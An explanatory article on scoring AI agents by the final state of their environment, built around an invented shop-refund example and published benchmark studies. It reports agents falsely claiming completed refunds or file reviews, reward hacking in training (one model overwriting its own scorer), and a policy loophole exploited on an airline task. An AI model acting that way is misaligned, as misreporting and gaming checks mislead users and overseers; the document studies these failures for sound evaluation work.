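# Scoring AI agents by the final state of the environment

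## What an agent changes and what a scorer can see

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Software around the model gives it tools for operations such as running a shell command, clicking a button on a web page or updating a row in a database. The model calls a tool, receives the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it stops or reaches a limit. Companies give agents jobs like fixing code, changing bookings and handling customer requests. To estimate how often an agent finishes these jobs, they give it test tasks and score each attempt.

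When a model answers a quiz question, the answer is the only thing to score. Agent tests differ because they require the model to take actions, as the guide to *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running such tests, points out. Those actions change things outside the model, and the agent's final message only reports them. A common way to score agents is therefore to ignore that message and examine the final state of the environment.

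The *environment* is whatever the agent can read and change during a task, such as a database, a file system or a website. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. The *transcript* is the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the results it received. The *final state* is the contents of the environment when the agent has stopped. A *scorer* is the procedure that turns the evidence from a run into a verdict of pass or fail. The verdict should match the *ground truth*, which is whether the task succeeded, but a scorer can pass a run that failed or fail one that succeeded.

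Terminology varies in the literature. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide Anthropic published in January 2026, uses "trial" for a run, "grader" for a scorer and "outcome" for the final state. Many research papers use "trajectory" for the transcript.

### A refund from order 1042

The example from here on is a small invented shop. A customer bought a $40 kettle and a $12 mug in one order, number 1042, and paid by card. The customer now wants to keep the mug, return the kettle and have its price refunded to the original card. An agent handles the request.

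The example follows the retail tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents. The simulated shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the correct result is the return of a single $54.04 water bottle from a larger order, refunded to a credit card.

The kettle shop's environment is a database with three tables: orders, refunds and messages. Each row of the orders table holds an order number, an item, its price, its status and the card used to pay for it. For simplicity, registering a return changes the item's status to "returned" immediately, without waiting for the parcel to arrive.

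| Table | Before the run | After a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| orders | 1042, kettle, $40, delivered, card ending 4417 | 1042, kettle, $40, returned, card ending 4417 |
| orders | 1042, mug, $12, delivered, card ending 4417 | the same |
| refunds | no row for order 1042 | 1042, kettle, $40, to card ending 4417 |
| messages | customer asks to return the kettle, keep the mug and have the refund on the original card | the same, plus a reply confirming a $40 refund to the card |

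The mug's row matters because it must stay unchanged, as must the rows of every other customer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar retail scenario, a change or refund to part of an order. Its checks for this scenario cover the state of the order, the refund and the absence of changes to any unrelated customer or item.

A row in the messages table proves only that the agent sent the message. An agent could send the same confirmation as in a correct run without registering a return or issuing a refund, which would leave the refunds table empty. A scorer therefore needs the other two tables to check whether the message is true.

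### From the starting state to the verdict

Thinkingbox, a test system that Li and colleagues built at Microsoft, contains 507 business tasks in retail, travel, insurance and internal support. At the start of a run, the software resets the database to a stored initial state and opens a separate session for the agent's tools. The agent then receives a simulated customer's opening request. At each turn, it either writes to the customer or calls a tool, which may change the database. The customer withholds some facts until the agent asks for them. When the agent stops or runs out of turns, the software works out what changed. It then applies a set of checks that the agent never sees, and the run passes only if every check holds.

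In the kettle shop, a good run might take five steps. The agent looks up order 1042, finds that the kettle has arrived and so qualifies for return, registers the return, issues a $40 refund to the card ending in 4417, and writes to the customer. The scorer reads the tables after the agent stops.

The reset matters because, without it, the refund row from one run could survive into the next, and the second agent would find half its work already done. Anthropic reports that in its own testing, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Anthropic advises starting every run from a clean environment.

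The agent and the scorer also have different views of the same database. In τ-bench, the agent learns about the database only from what its tools return, and the simulated customer knows only the conversation. The scorer compares the whole database with the correct result. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) has a similar contrast in six small applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. Its agents work from screenshots, with a text outline of the page for models that can use one, while the scorer reads the complete underlying data. A calendar event that has scrolled off the agent's screen is still in the list that the scorer reads.

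For tasks on a file system, the usual environment is a container, which works like a small, isolated computer that the tester can create and discard as needed. Inspect gives each test item its own container. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide, scorers can run commands and read files in the container just as the agent's tools can. A scorer can therefore open the file the agent was supposed to write, or run the program it was supposed to repair.

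A run may end without a verdict because a container crashes or the scoring code has a bug. If the scorer uses a *model judge*, a language model that decides whether a run met a stated criterion, the judge's reply may also be unreadable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* separates these errors from failures by the agent. Its worked example has four test items: one correct, one incorrect, one on which the scoring code raised an error, and one with an unreadable reply from the judge. Inspect counts only the first two, so it reports an accuracy of one half.

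Testers also repeat runs, since a model may behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times with each model. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 18 models they tested, passed 66.5% of its runs, but it passed all 20 runs on only 47.5% of the tasks. Both figures are calculated from the scorer's verdicts, so both depend on the scorer being right.

### What the agent reports and what the database holds

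Anthropic illustrates its definition of an outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end the transcript by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the environment's database. The agent's claim and the database usually agree, and scorers that read databases are needed mainly for the cases where they don't.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim to have completed an action when the database shows they haven't. Advani examined the 1,730 runs that had failed according to the database, out of 9,876 published runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A text search sorted the agents' closing messages into those that claimed a completed action, those that admitted failure or handed the customer over, and those that were unclear. The agent falsely claimed completion in 45% of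 the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs, typically by announcing a refund or return that wasn't in the database. The 616 false claims come to about 6% of all runs.

In a third domain, telecom support, the figure was only 3% of failures. There the simulated customer can check the device's state and so could notice that nothing has changed. Advani offers this only as a possible explanation, since it rests on one domain and 15 cases.

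Newer models still claim to have done work that they haven't. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. The files fitted within every model's input limit, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The test was lenient, since it counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it appeared anywhere in the tool results. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. Reading a file does not alter it, so Smyth and colleagues had to compare the agents' claims with the tool calls in the transcript.

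Following their method, a scorer for the kettle shop could, as a compromise, ignore the agent's prose and check the transcript for a refund call that returned a success message. That is much better evidence than the agent's word, but it can still mislead. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to return an item to an online shop, and the experimenters made the network send back a forged success response. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, submitted the return and declared itself finished at the fifth step without ever checking the order's status. Every line of that transcript is consistent with a completed return. Because the experimenters planted the fault, the case doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that a tool result, like the agent's own account, is a report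 that can be false.

An agent can also fail when a tool's success message is accurate. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid calls that changed the database. An agent may call the right tool on the wrong record, or make an extra change nobody asked for. If the kettle agent refunds the mug, the refund tool will correctly report success.

A scorer that relies on output alone should therefore be too generous, and one direct comparison points that way, though it covered only two models. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus the same tasks in two forms. In the first, they had to change the actual state of the tools they were using. In the second, they only had to write text simulating the expected changes. Both models scored higher on the text version, where a failed write or a missing file could not count against them.

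### Many routes to the same rows

Many earlier tests compared the agent's actions, step by step, with a single recorded demonstration of each task. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) points out that under exact matching, an agent that takes one exploratory step missing from the demonstration fails, even if it then completes the task. People who checked runs by hand often gave higher scores than the matching procedure did. The kettle agent could find the order by its number or by the customer's name, and read the returns policy twice or not at all, and still produce the same rows. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made this argument for web tasks. It introduced working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, along with 812 tasks and programs that check whether the goal was achieved, for instance by looking for a planned route in the file where the agent was to write it.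 Ullrich and colleagues also reject the imitation of demonstrations because "many roads lead to Rome", and Anthropic says from experience that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee.

Checking results has since become routine in several kinds of test. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes it as the standard way to report τ-bench scores, and counts a task as solved if it ends in a state equivalent to a predefined target. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks, also checks the content and behaviour of the final state, so a different sequence of correct commands still passes.

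Some researchers still compare an agent's steps with a demonstration because they want to know where a run went wrong or how well the agent plans. *DynSTEER* (2026) notes that the evaluators they use still mostly rely on a single reference path and so penalise legitimate alternatives. *A Matter of TASTE* acknowledges that checking only the final state does not measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation. An agent that returns the kettle in five steps leaves the same rows in the orders and refunds tables as one that takes fifty and makes the customer answer the same question three times.

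## Why the check should hold exactly when the task succeeded

If the route to a result doesn't matter, a scorer only needs a rule for telling good results from bad ones. Write Ω for the set of all the ways a run could leave the environment. In the kettle shop, each member of Ω is one possible set of contents for the orders, refunds and messages tables. Nothing may have changed, or the right card may have received $40, or the agent may have refunded the whole $52 order. The *success set*, S, contains the outcomes that count as having done the task. A check is a function c that takes an outcome ω and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The ideal check has this property:

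c(ω) = 1 if and only if ω is in S.

Even if everyone agrees on what belongs in S, and the tables hold enough information to determine it, the check can still go wrong in two ways. It can pass an outcome that isn't a success, or fail one that is. The "if and only if" condition rules out both errors.

### False passes and false fails

A check that looks only for a $40 refund row for order 1042 never rejects a successful run, because every correct run leaves that row. But it also passes a run that sent the money to somebody else's card or refunded the mug as well. Passing a run that did not succeed is called a *false pass*.

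A check that compares all three tables, letter by letter, with a copy saved from one correct run won't pass a wrong result. But it can also fail an agent that did the job (a *false fail*), such as one that wrote "Your $40 is on its way" where the saved copy has "We have refunded $40".

Either error is easy to eliminate alone, since a check that always returns 0 has no false passes and one that always returns 1 has no false fails. A useless check can also have fairly high accuracy. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had bankers decide whether agents' work met each of 2,464 criteria drawn from investment-banking tasks. The work met 66.3% of them, so a judge that always answers "met" is right 66.3% of the time but detects no failures. Describing a scorer therefore takes at least two numbers, one for each kind of error.

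A false fail also does different harm from a false pass, because it hides an agent's ability and leads people to look for weaknesses the agent doesn't have. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to revive software that no longer runs and to rebuild engineering programs from public specifications. They logged 28 defects in their own scorers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. They had first blamed the model for 27 of the 28.

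A false pass hides an agent's inability and misleads people who later rely on the agent. In one task from Liu and colleagues, agents had to build a fluid-dynamics solver. Their audit found that a 134-line program could pass in full by evaluating formulas printed in the task's specification and reporting a hard-coded zero for the error diagnostic. The program had no grid and simulated nothing, so a pass on that task was no evidence that an agent had built a solver. False passes are probably also harder to find than false failures, because people are more likely to investigate a good model's surprising failure than a welcome success.

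### Postconditions and test oracles

Computer scientists faced this problem long before anyone built AI agents. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the logic of program correctness to articles by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and C. A. R. Hoare (1969). In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. Programmers now call R a postcondition. Hoare observed that such conditions usually state general properties of the variables' values and relationships between them, rather than giving each variable a particular value. A scorer's check is a postcondition too. For example, many different database states satisfy the check "The card that paid has received $40."

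Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The postcondition requires that x equal the remainder plus y times the quotient, and that the remainder be smaller than y. Hoare called this condition "necessary (but not sufficient)" for correctness. One reason it isn't sufficient is that P {Q} R can hold even if the program never stops, and this program runs forever when y is 0.

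A check can also pass wrongly if the program can change the values the check uses. The program could set y to 1 and everything else to 0, which satisfies both requirements without dividing anything. Similarly, if the kettle shop's check compares the refund with the price now in the orders table, an agent could change the kettle's price to $1, refund $1 and pass. The check has to use the price from before the run.

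Hoare wanted to prove R for every possible run by reasoning from the program's text. Nobody can derive an agent's choices from a text in that way, so a scorer evaluates the postcondition on one finished run at a time. Used this way, the postcondition is a testing tool, which software testers call a "test oracle". According to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, the term first appeared in work by William Howden in 1978. In a 1981 passage quoted by DevelopSense, a software-testing site, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, which might consist of final values or intermediate traces. Agent testers also choose between checking the final state and checking the transcript.

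Barr and colleagues split the ideal into two properties. A *sound* oracle accepts only correct behaviour, so it has no false passes, and a *complete* oracle accepts all correct behaviour, so it has no false fails. Both are defined against a ground truth that always gives the right answer, which they say nobody can know outside the most trivial cases. They also hold that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* responds with a softer definition, in which an oracle is a tool that helps someone decide whether a program passed and will sometimes point to the wrong decision.

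### Passing without the skill

Even a perfect check establishes only that a run succeeded. People who test agents usually want to know whether the agent can do this kind of work, which is a different question. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, therefore set two conditions. *Task validity* means that succeeding at the task is equivalent to having the capability under test. *Outcome validity* means that a pass is equivalent to success. When both hold, a pass is evidence of capability:

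capability ⇔ success ⇔ pass.

Outcome validity can hold while task validity fails. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are impossible by design. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, which is also what an agent leaves if it returns only empty responses. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks without looking up any ticket rules, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed 35%.

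Zhu and colleagues place this example under task validity in their introduction and later under the checks for outcome validity. Either can be right, depending on what belongs in S. If success only means leaving the database alone, the empty agent's passes are all correct and the tasks fail to test the skill. If success also means telling the customer that the ticket can't be changed, those passes are false. An airline would surely want the second definition, because the empty agent never replies to the customer.

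Zhu and colleagues report that KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them by going outside its allotted space. Code that did this would return exactly the right numbers. A scorer that compares numbers would correctly find a match and pass the code, but the pass wouldn't show whether the agent can write the computation.

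Task validity can also fail when an agent has the skill a task is meant to test but can't finish the task. Some of the websites in WebArena limited how many requests an agent could make, which stopped agents from finishing tasks. The fail verdicts in those runs were accurate, because the work wasn't done, but the agents may well have had the skill.

A single run cannot measure an agent's capability exactly, because the same agent often passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. Testers therefore average over many runs and tasks, and the scorer's errors affect that average predictably.

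### From the true success rate to the score

Let p be the true success rate, meaning the share of runs that really succeed. Let a be the share of successes that the scorer accepts, and b the share of failures that it accepts. An ideal scorer has a = 1 and b = 0. Passes come from two places. Successful runs make up a share p of the total and the scorer accepts a of them, which gives pa. Failed runs make up the remaining 1 − p and the scorer accepts b of them, which gives (1 − p)b. The observed pass rate q is the sum:

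q = pa + (1 − p)b.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the same formula with different letters. Rearranged as q = b + (a − b)p, it describes a straight line. An agent that never succeeds still scores b, and each additional point of true success (p) adds only a − b points to the score (q). If a equals b, the scorer accepts successes and failures equally often, so the score doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds. Otherwise, anyone who knows a and b can estimate p from q.

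The table covers 1,000 runs for three invented agents. The first takes a very hard test, and the other two, A and B, compete on an easier one.

| | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | True success rate | Score | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a very hard test | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 2% | 6.8% | 28% |
| Agent A | 380 of 400 | 150 of 600 | 40% | 53% | 72% |
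| Agent B | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 50% | 50% | 95% |

The scorer on the very hard test has low error rates (a = 0.95 and b = 0.05), but the agent fails so often that the small share of failures that pass still outnumbers the successes. The score is more than three times the true success rate, and anyone who collected the passing runs to learn how the agent solves these problems would mostly be reading failures.

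This arithmetic also applies to false fails. With the same scorer and an agent that succeeds 98% of the time, 68 runs in 1,000 fail the check, and only 19 of those are real failures. As agents improve, false fails make up a larger share of recorded failures. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found so many more false fails than false passes, since their strongest model revived all ten of their broken programs.

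The scorer got 50 of Agent B's 1,000 runs wrong, but B's score happens to equal its true success rate because the 25 false passes and 25 false fails cancel out. Agent A is worse than Agent B but scores higher, because the scorer accepts a quarter of A's failures and only a twentieth of B's.

One scorer can have two values of b because b depends on how an agent fails as well as on the check. Suppose the kettle shop's check ignores which card received the refund. It will always catch an agent that typically fails by forgetting the refund, but never one that typically fails by picking the wrong card.

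Iyengar measured how much b can vary, using programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The exercises' original tests served as the scorer, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were actually correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, b correlated strongly with ability, so in these data false passes mostly exaggerated the lead of the stronger models. The reversal between A and B requires the weaker agent's failures to pass the check more often, which is more plausible for two agents of similar strength than for a weak model and a strong one.

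A strong model's passes can be more trustworthy than a weak model's even if its b is higher. Suppose the weak model truly succeeds 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two values of b, about 12% of the weak model's passes are false, against 3% of the strong model's. The weak model's share is larger because it fails much more often, so it has more chances to produce a false pass.

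### More runs, the same error

Averaging over more runs steadies a score that would otherwise jump around, but the average settles on q and not on p.

With 100 runs each, the 95% interval for the score is about 43% to 63% for agent A and 40% to 60% for agent B, so a careful tester would not rank them. With 10,000 runs each, the intervals shrink to 52–54% and 49–51%, so the tester would conclude with high statistical confidence that A is better, even though A is the worse agent.

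The pattern of the errors also matters, for instance when Li and colleagues count the tasks on which a model passes all 20 runs. Suppose a scorer rejects 5% of a flawless agent's successes (a = 0.95). If those errors fall at random across runs, the agent passes all 20 runs on about 36% of tasks (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). If the scorer instead rejects every run on the same 5% of tasks, the agent passes all 20 on 95% of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies a test suite already in use and describes its errors as persistent and tied to particular tasks, which is closer to the second case. A program that checks a final state will normally give the same wrong verdict each time it checks that state.

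Model judges vary from one call to the next. Taking a majority vote over several calls removes mistakes that judges make separately, but reinforces the ones they share. Iyengar tested this kind of voting with eight judges on mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. In mathematics, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority over nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% in mathematics, but cut it by a quarter on the science questions.

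### Retrying until the scorer passes a run

Developers also use scorers to choose which attempt to keep. If the scorer rejects the result of an attempt, the agent starts again from a clean environment. This seems to make a weak agent strong, since an agent that succeeds 2% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 500 attempts.

The trouble is that the procedure stops at the first pass, whether real or false. On any single attempt, the chance of a real pass is pa and the chance of any pass is q. The share of passes that are real is therefore pa/q, and it is the same on the hundredth attempt as on the first. After up to N attempts, the chance of ending with a correct result is

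(pa/q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the scorer has accepted something by then. It rises towards 1, so the whole expression rises towards pa/q but never exceeds it.

On the very hard test, one attempt has a 1.9% chance of producing an accepted, correct result. Fifty attempts raise that to 27% but also create a 70% chance of ending with an accepted failure. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed is 64%, and the 27% falls well short of that because a false pass so often ends the search first. A false fail does much less damage, since it only leads to another attempt.

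Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), when many researchers hoped that repeated attempts would let cheap models match expensive ones. They also showed that the problem gets worse on a mix of easy and hard tasks. The agent soon passes the easy tasks, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones, where a larger share of passes is false.

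Their model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval treats 58% of the tasks as easy and 42% as hard. Llama writes a correct program on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these figures, 16% of the programs that pass on a first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on a second attempt and 58% on a third.

Stroebl and colleagues then counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each false pass as a loss. When the loss was 4, all four models they plotted did best by stopping after five attempts or fewer, even if computing cost nothing. When the loss was high enough, the best policy was not to attempt the task. The models and exercises are old now, and stronger agents have a higher p, which raises the ceiling. But the ceiling reaches 1 only if p reaches 1 or b falls to 0. For a checker of formal mathematical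 proofs, b is 0 when the formal statement is the right one.

### Training on the score

Dücker and colleagues note that the grade used to measure an agent can also serve as the reward for training it. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passed. The average reward is q, so training pushes q up.

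If a and b stay fixed, the only way to raise q is to raise p, and the scorer's errors do limited harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on the subject, explains why. The common training method compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. The constant b cancels in that comparison, so the learning signal is only multiplied by a − b, and random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study the review cites, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed with 30% flipped.

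But b can rise during training, because a model can learn to fail in ways that the scorer accepts. Suppose p falls from 0.40 to 0.30 while b rises from 0.05 to 0.60, with a fixed at 0.95. The average reward rises from 0.41 to about 0.71, which looks like progress. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies rising reward combined with falling performance on the intended task as the signature of *reward hacking*. The model doesn't need access to the scorer's code to do this. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) explains that repeated rewards are enough to guide it towards gaps in the scorer.

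Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed that such gaps can have very different effects. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact scorer exists, and introduced one fault at a time into the scoring. When the scorer rejected correct answers in a common mathematical notation, the model learned to avoid that notation and ended up about as accurate as it did with exact scoring. When the scorer accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. Almost all attempts then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

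Two other faults each made the scorer accept any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that when the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly sound reasoning and stalled at 64% accuracy. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% with clean rewards. Egashira and colleagues stress that a low rate of false passes at the start of training doesn't rule out such a collapse.

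The number of errors in a scorer is a poor predictor of how much they will harm training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared repairs that removed the same number of errors from a scorer and found that true accuracy after training differed by up to 38 points. Its experiments varied how many tasks accepted the same wrong answer, because one trick that works everywhere is easier to learn than a separate trick for each task.

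Naturally occurring errors can have milder effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tests with natural gaps, in which training on the leaky tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on separate tests barely changed. In a far more extreme case, a model that could overwrite the program that scored it eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming exercises, but an agent that can change files or databases has more ways to reach its scorer than a model that can only write an answer.

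## Deciding which outcomes count as success

The designer of a task has to decide which outcomes belong in the success set before writing any check, because nobody can tell whether a scorer made a mistake without knowing that set. The designer usually starts with a short instruction from someone who assumed a lot without saying it. The kettle shop's customer wants to return the kettle, keep the mug and have the refund on the original card. The request leaves out the refund amount, the card number, the other customers' orders and what the reply should contain, and a run can go wrong on any of these.

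### From a request to a success set

Four questions do most of the work.

| Question | Answer for the kettle shop | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true at the end? | The kettle's status is "returned" and the card ending 4417 has received $40 | The request, read together with the order |
| What may vary? | The wording of the reply and the agent's route to the result | The shop has no reason to care |
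| What must stay as it was? | The mug's row, the prices and every other customer's rows | What any shop would expect |
| Which policies bind the agent? | Only delivered items can go back, refunds go to the card that paid, and the customer gets a truthful reply | The shop's written policy |

The customer never mentions $40 or 4417. Both come from the order's row, so the request is precise only because the database holds a single answer. *SABER* (2025) audited *τ-bench* and found retail tasks that lacked a single answer because they said to "pay with the credit card" when the customer had several cards on file. The designer of such a task has to decide whether any of the cards is acceptable or whether the agent should have asked which to use.

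Instructions rarely list what must stay the same, because a customer asking for a refund usually won't think to add that the agent shouldn't delete other people's orders. A sensible default is to require everything outside the request to stay unchanged. Policies can also rule out a result the customer wants. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and a customer's kettle arrived 40 days ago, refunding it doesn't count as success.

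That leaves outcomes that neither the request nor the policy covers. Suppose the agent can also send e-mail, and after replying in the chat it sends a second confirmation that way. Some shops would welcome the e-mail and others would call it a nuisance. The designer can forbid extra e-mails in the policy that the agent reads, or accept runs with and without one. Leaving the policy alone and failing the run would be unfair, because the agent had no way to know. (An e-mail that confirms an $80 refund is another matter, since it is false.)

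Designers can look for such gaps before any agent attempts the task. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the written policies of τ²-bench by putting four questions to each clause. Applied to the kettle shop's 30-day rule and its rule about cards, they might go as follows:

- Scope: does the rule cover this case at all, for instance when the kettle was a gift and the recipient wants to return it?
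- Boundary: does the thirtieth day count?
- Composition: if the shop also allows exchanges, can a customer restart the 30 days by exchanging the kettle first?
- Assumption: what happens if the customer split the payment between two cards, when the policy assumes one?

A success set only has to classify the outcomes that an agent can produce. Cao found 15 gaps in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Five of the airline gaps affected seven of the 50 existing airline tasks. Neither retail gap affected any existing task, because modifying an order changes its status and the retail tools then reject further changes, so no run can reach the disputed outcomes.

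### Would two experts agree?

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict, and if they could pass the task themselves. For the kettle shop, two returns clerks could each read the request, the policy and the final tables, without seeing the scorer, and write down "pass" or "fail". They would surely agree about a perfect run and about an empty refunds table, so those outcomes test very little. Doubtful outcomes, such as two refunds of $20 or $40 in store credit, are more useful. If the clerks disagree, their reasons should show what the instruction is missing.

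In published studies, people agree on whether the agent succeeded in most runs, but not all. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had nine graduate students review recordings of agents using phones, with two to four students per run. On average, pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, since about half the runs were successes.

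*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports annotator agreement for three agents that operate computers. The annotators followed a written rubric, and agreement ranged from 89.2% to 98.6%. The top figure is less impressive than it looks because much of that agreement could occur by chance. Its κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86. This implies a chance agreement of about 90%, which happens when one verdict is much more common than the other.

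Annotators can disagree because one of them missed a screenshot, just as they can because the task is unclear, so these figures don't measure ambiguity alone. In both studies, people settled the disputed verdicts through discussion or a third annotator. That works well when someone overlooked something. When the dispute is about what the instruction meant, it produces a label for that run but leaves the instruction unclear for the next agent.

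### Checking only what the agent could know

Two experts may also agree because they share knowledge that the agent lacks. Anthropic's second rule is therefore that everything a scorer checks should be clear from the task description. Its example comes from Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a command line. If a task asks for a script without specifying a file path, but the tests look for it at one particular path, an agent can write a correct script, save it in another folder and fail. The success set implied by the instruction includes a working script in any reasonable folder, but the tests accept only one. The designer can fix this by stating the path or making the tests search more widely.

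Bercovich (2026) argues in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that the instruction should be specific enough that meeting it implies passing the tests. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, has seen tests check for the Python library Pandas when the task never asked for it. Another task required file permissions that let only certain people perform certain operations. One group of tests tried the operations, and a second group inspected the permission settings, even though different settings might have had the same effect.

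In cases like these, dropping the test is better than lengthening the instruction. Bercovich prefers short instructions because each added detail may introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests miss. Long formatting rules also change what a task measures, so an agent may fail for putting a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), which sets out the UK AI Security Institute's requirements for new tests, likewise warns that an overly strict response format can make a model look less capable than it is.

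Sometimes the instruction and the check contradict each other. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the instruction was to reach a stated score but the grading required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. In a Terminal-Bench task, the instruction specified PostgreSQL, a database system with its own dialect of the query language SQL, but the tests required the dialect of a different system, Spark.

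That task was one of 28, out of 89, that were repaired in Terminal-Bench (2026) in May 2026. Other repairs fixed tasks whose outside resources had changed or whose time or memory limits were too tight. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the agents' order, with a rank correlation of 0.958. So the faults had distorted estimates of the agents' abilities much more than comparisons between agents.

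Careful review reduces these faults but doesn't eliminate them. For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench asked contributors for tasks that a solution passes "if and only if it correctly completes the task", and domain experts checked each instruction against its tests. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench still had to fix 19 tasks that were misspecified or gave unreliable results.

### The basic economy loophole

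Choosing a verdict is harder when an agent finds a good result that the designer never considered. In one τ²-bench scenario, a distressed airline customer wants to fly two days later than booked. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights like this customer's, so the benchmark expects the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, found a solution using two other rules. Any customer may change cabin, and customers outside basic economy may change flights, so the agent could upgrade the customer first and then move the flights, at extra cost to the customer. The scorer marked this solution as a failure.

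Anthropic described the behaviour rather differently in two documents. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, it called the behaviour an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, but conceded that such cleverness could count as reward hacking in other contexts. In the system card, a longer technical document about the model, Anthropic treated it as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy.

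The argument for a pass is that the agent had only the written policy and the customer's request to go on. The policy allowed each step, and the customer got the flight. The airline arguably also got what it wanted, since restrictions on cheap tickets encourage people who need flexibility to pay more, and this customer did. Cao found that τ²-bench expects the same solution in task 32, where the correct result is an upgrade from basic economy followed by a change of flights.

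However, a ban on changing cheap tickets achieves little if agents tell customers how to get around it. The airline presumably wanted to prevent the change itself, whatever steps led to it. Anthropic notes that the agent could downgrade the ticket again afterwards, so the airline might not even keep the higher fare. The agent also works for the airline, not just the customer, and a human clerk who spotted the gap would probably ask a supervisor before using it. *PolicyBank* (2026) treats the written policy as a flawed statement of what the company requires and the benchmark's expected answers as the real requirement, which supports the fail verdict.

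The agent couldn't see those expected answers, which weakens the case for failure. When Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it ruled out every path to a modification, the model stopped using the loophole, so it could follow the stricter rule but hadn't originally been given it. Failing the task is therefore poor evidence that the model disregards policies. A pass would also be poor evidence that it respects them, because a real airline might well object to what it did. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

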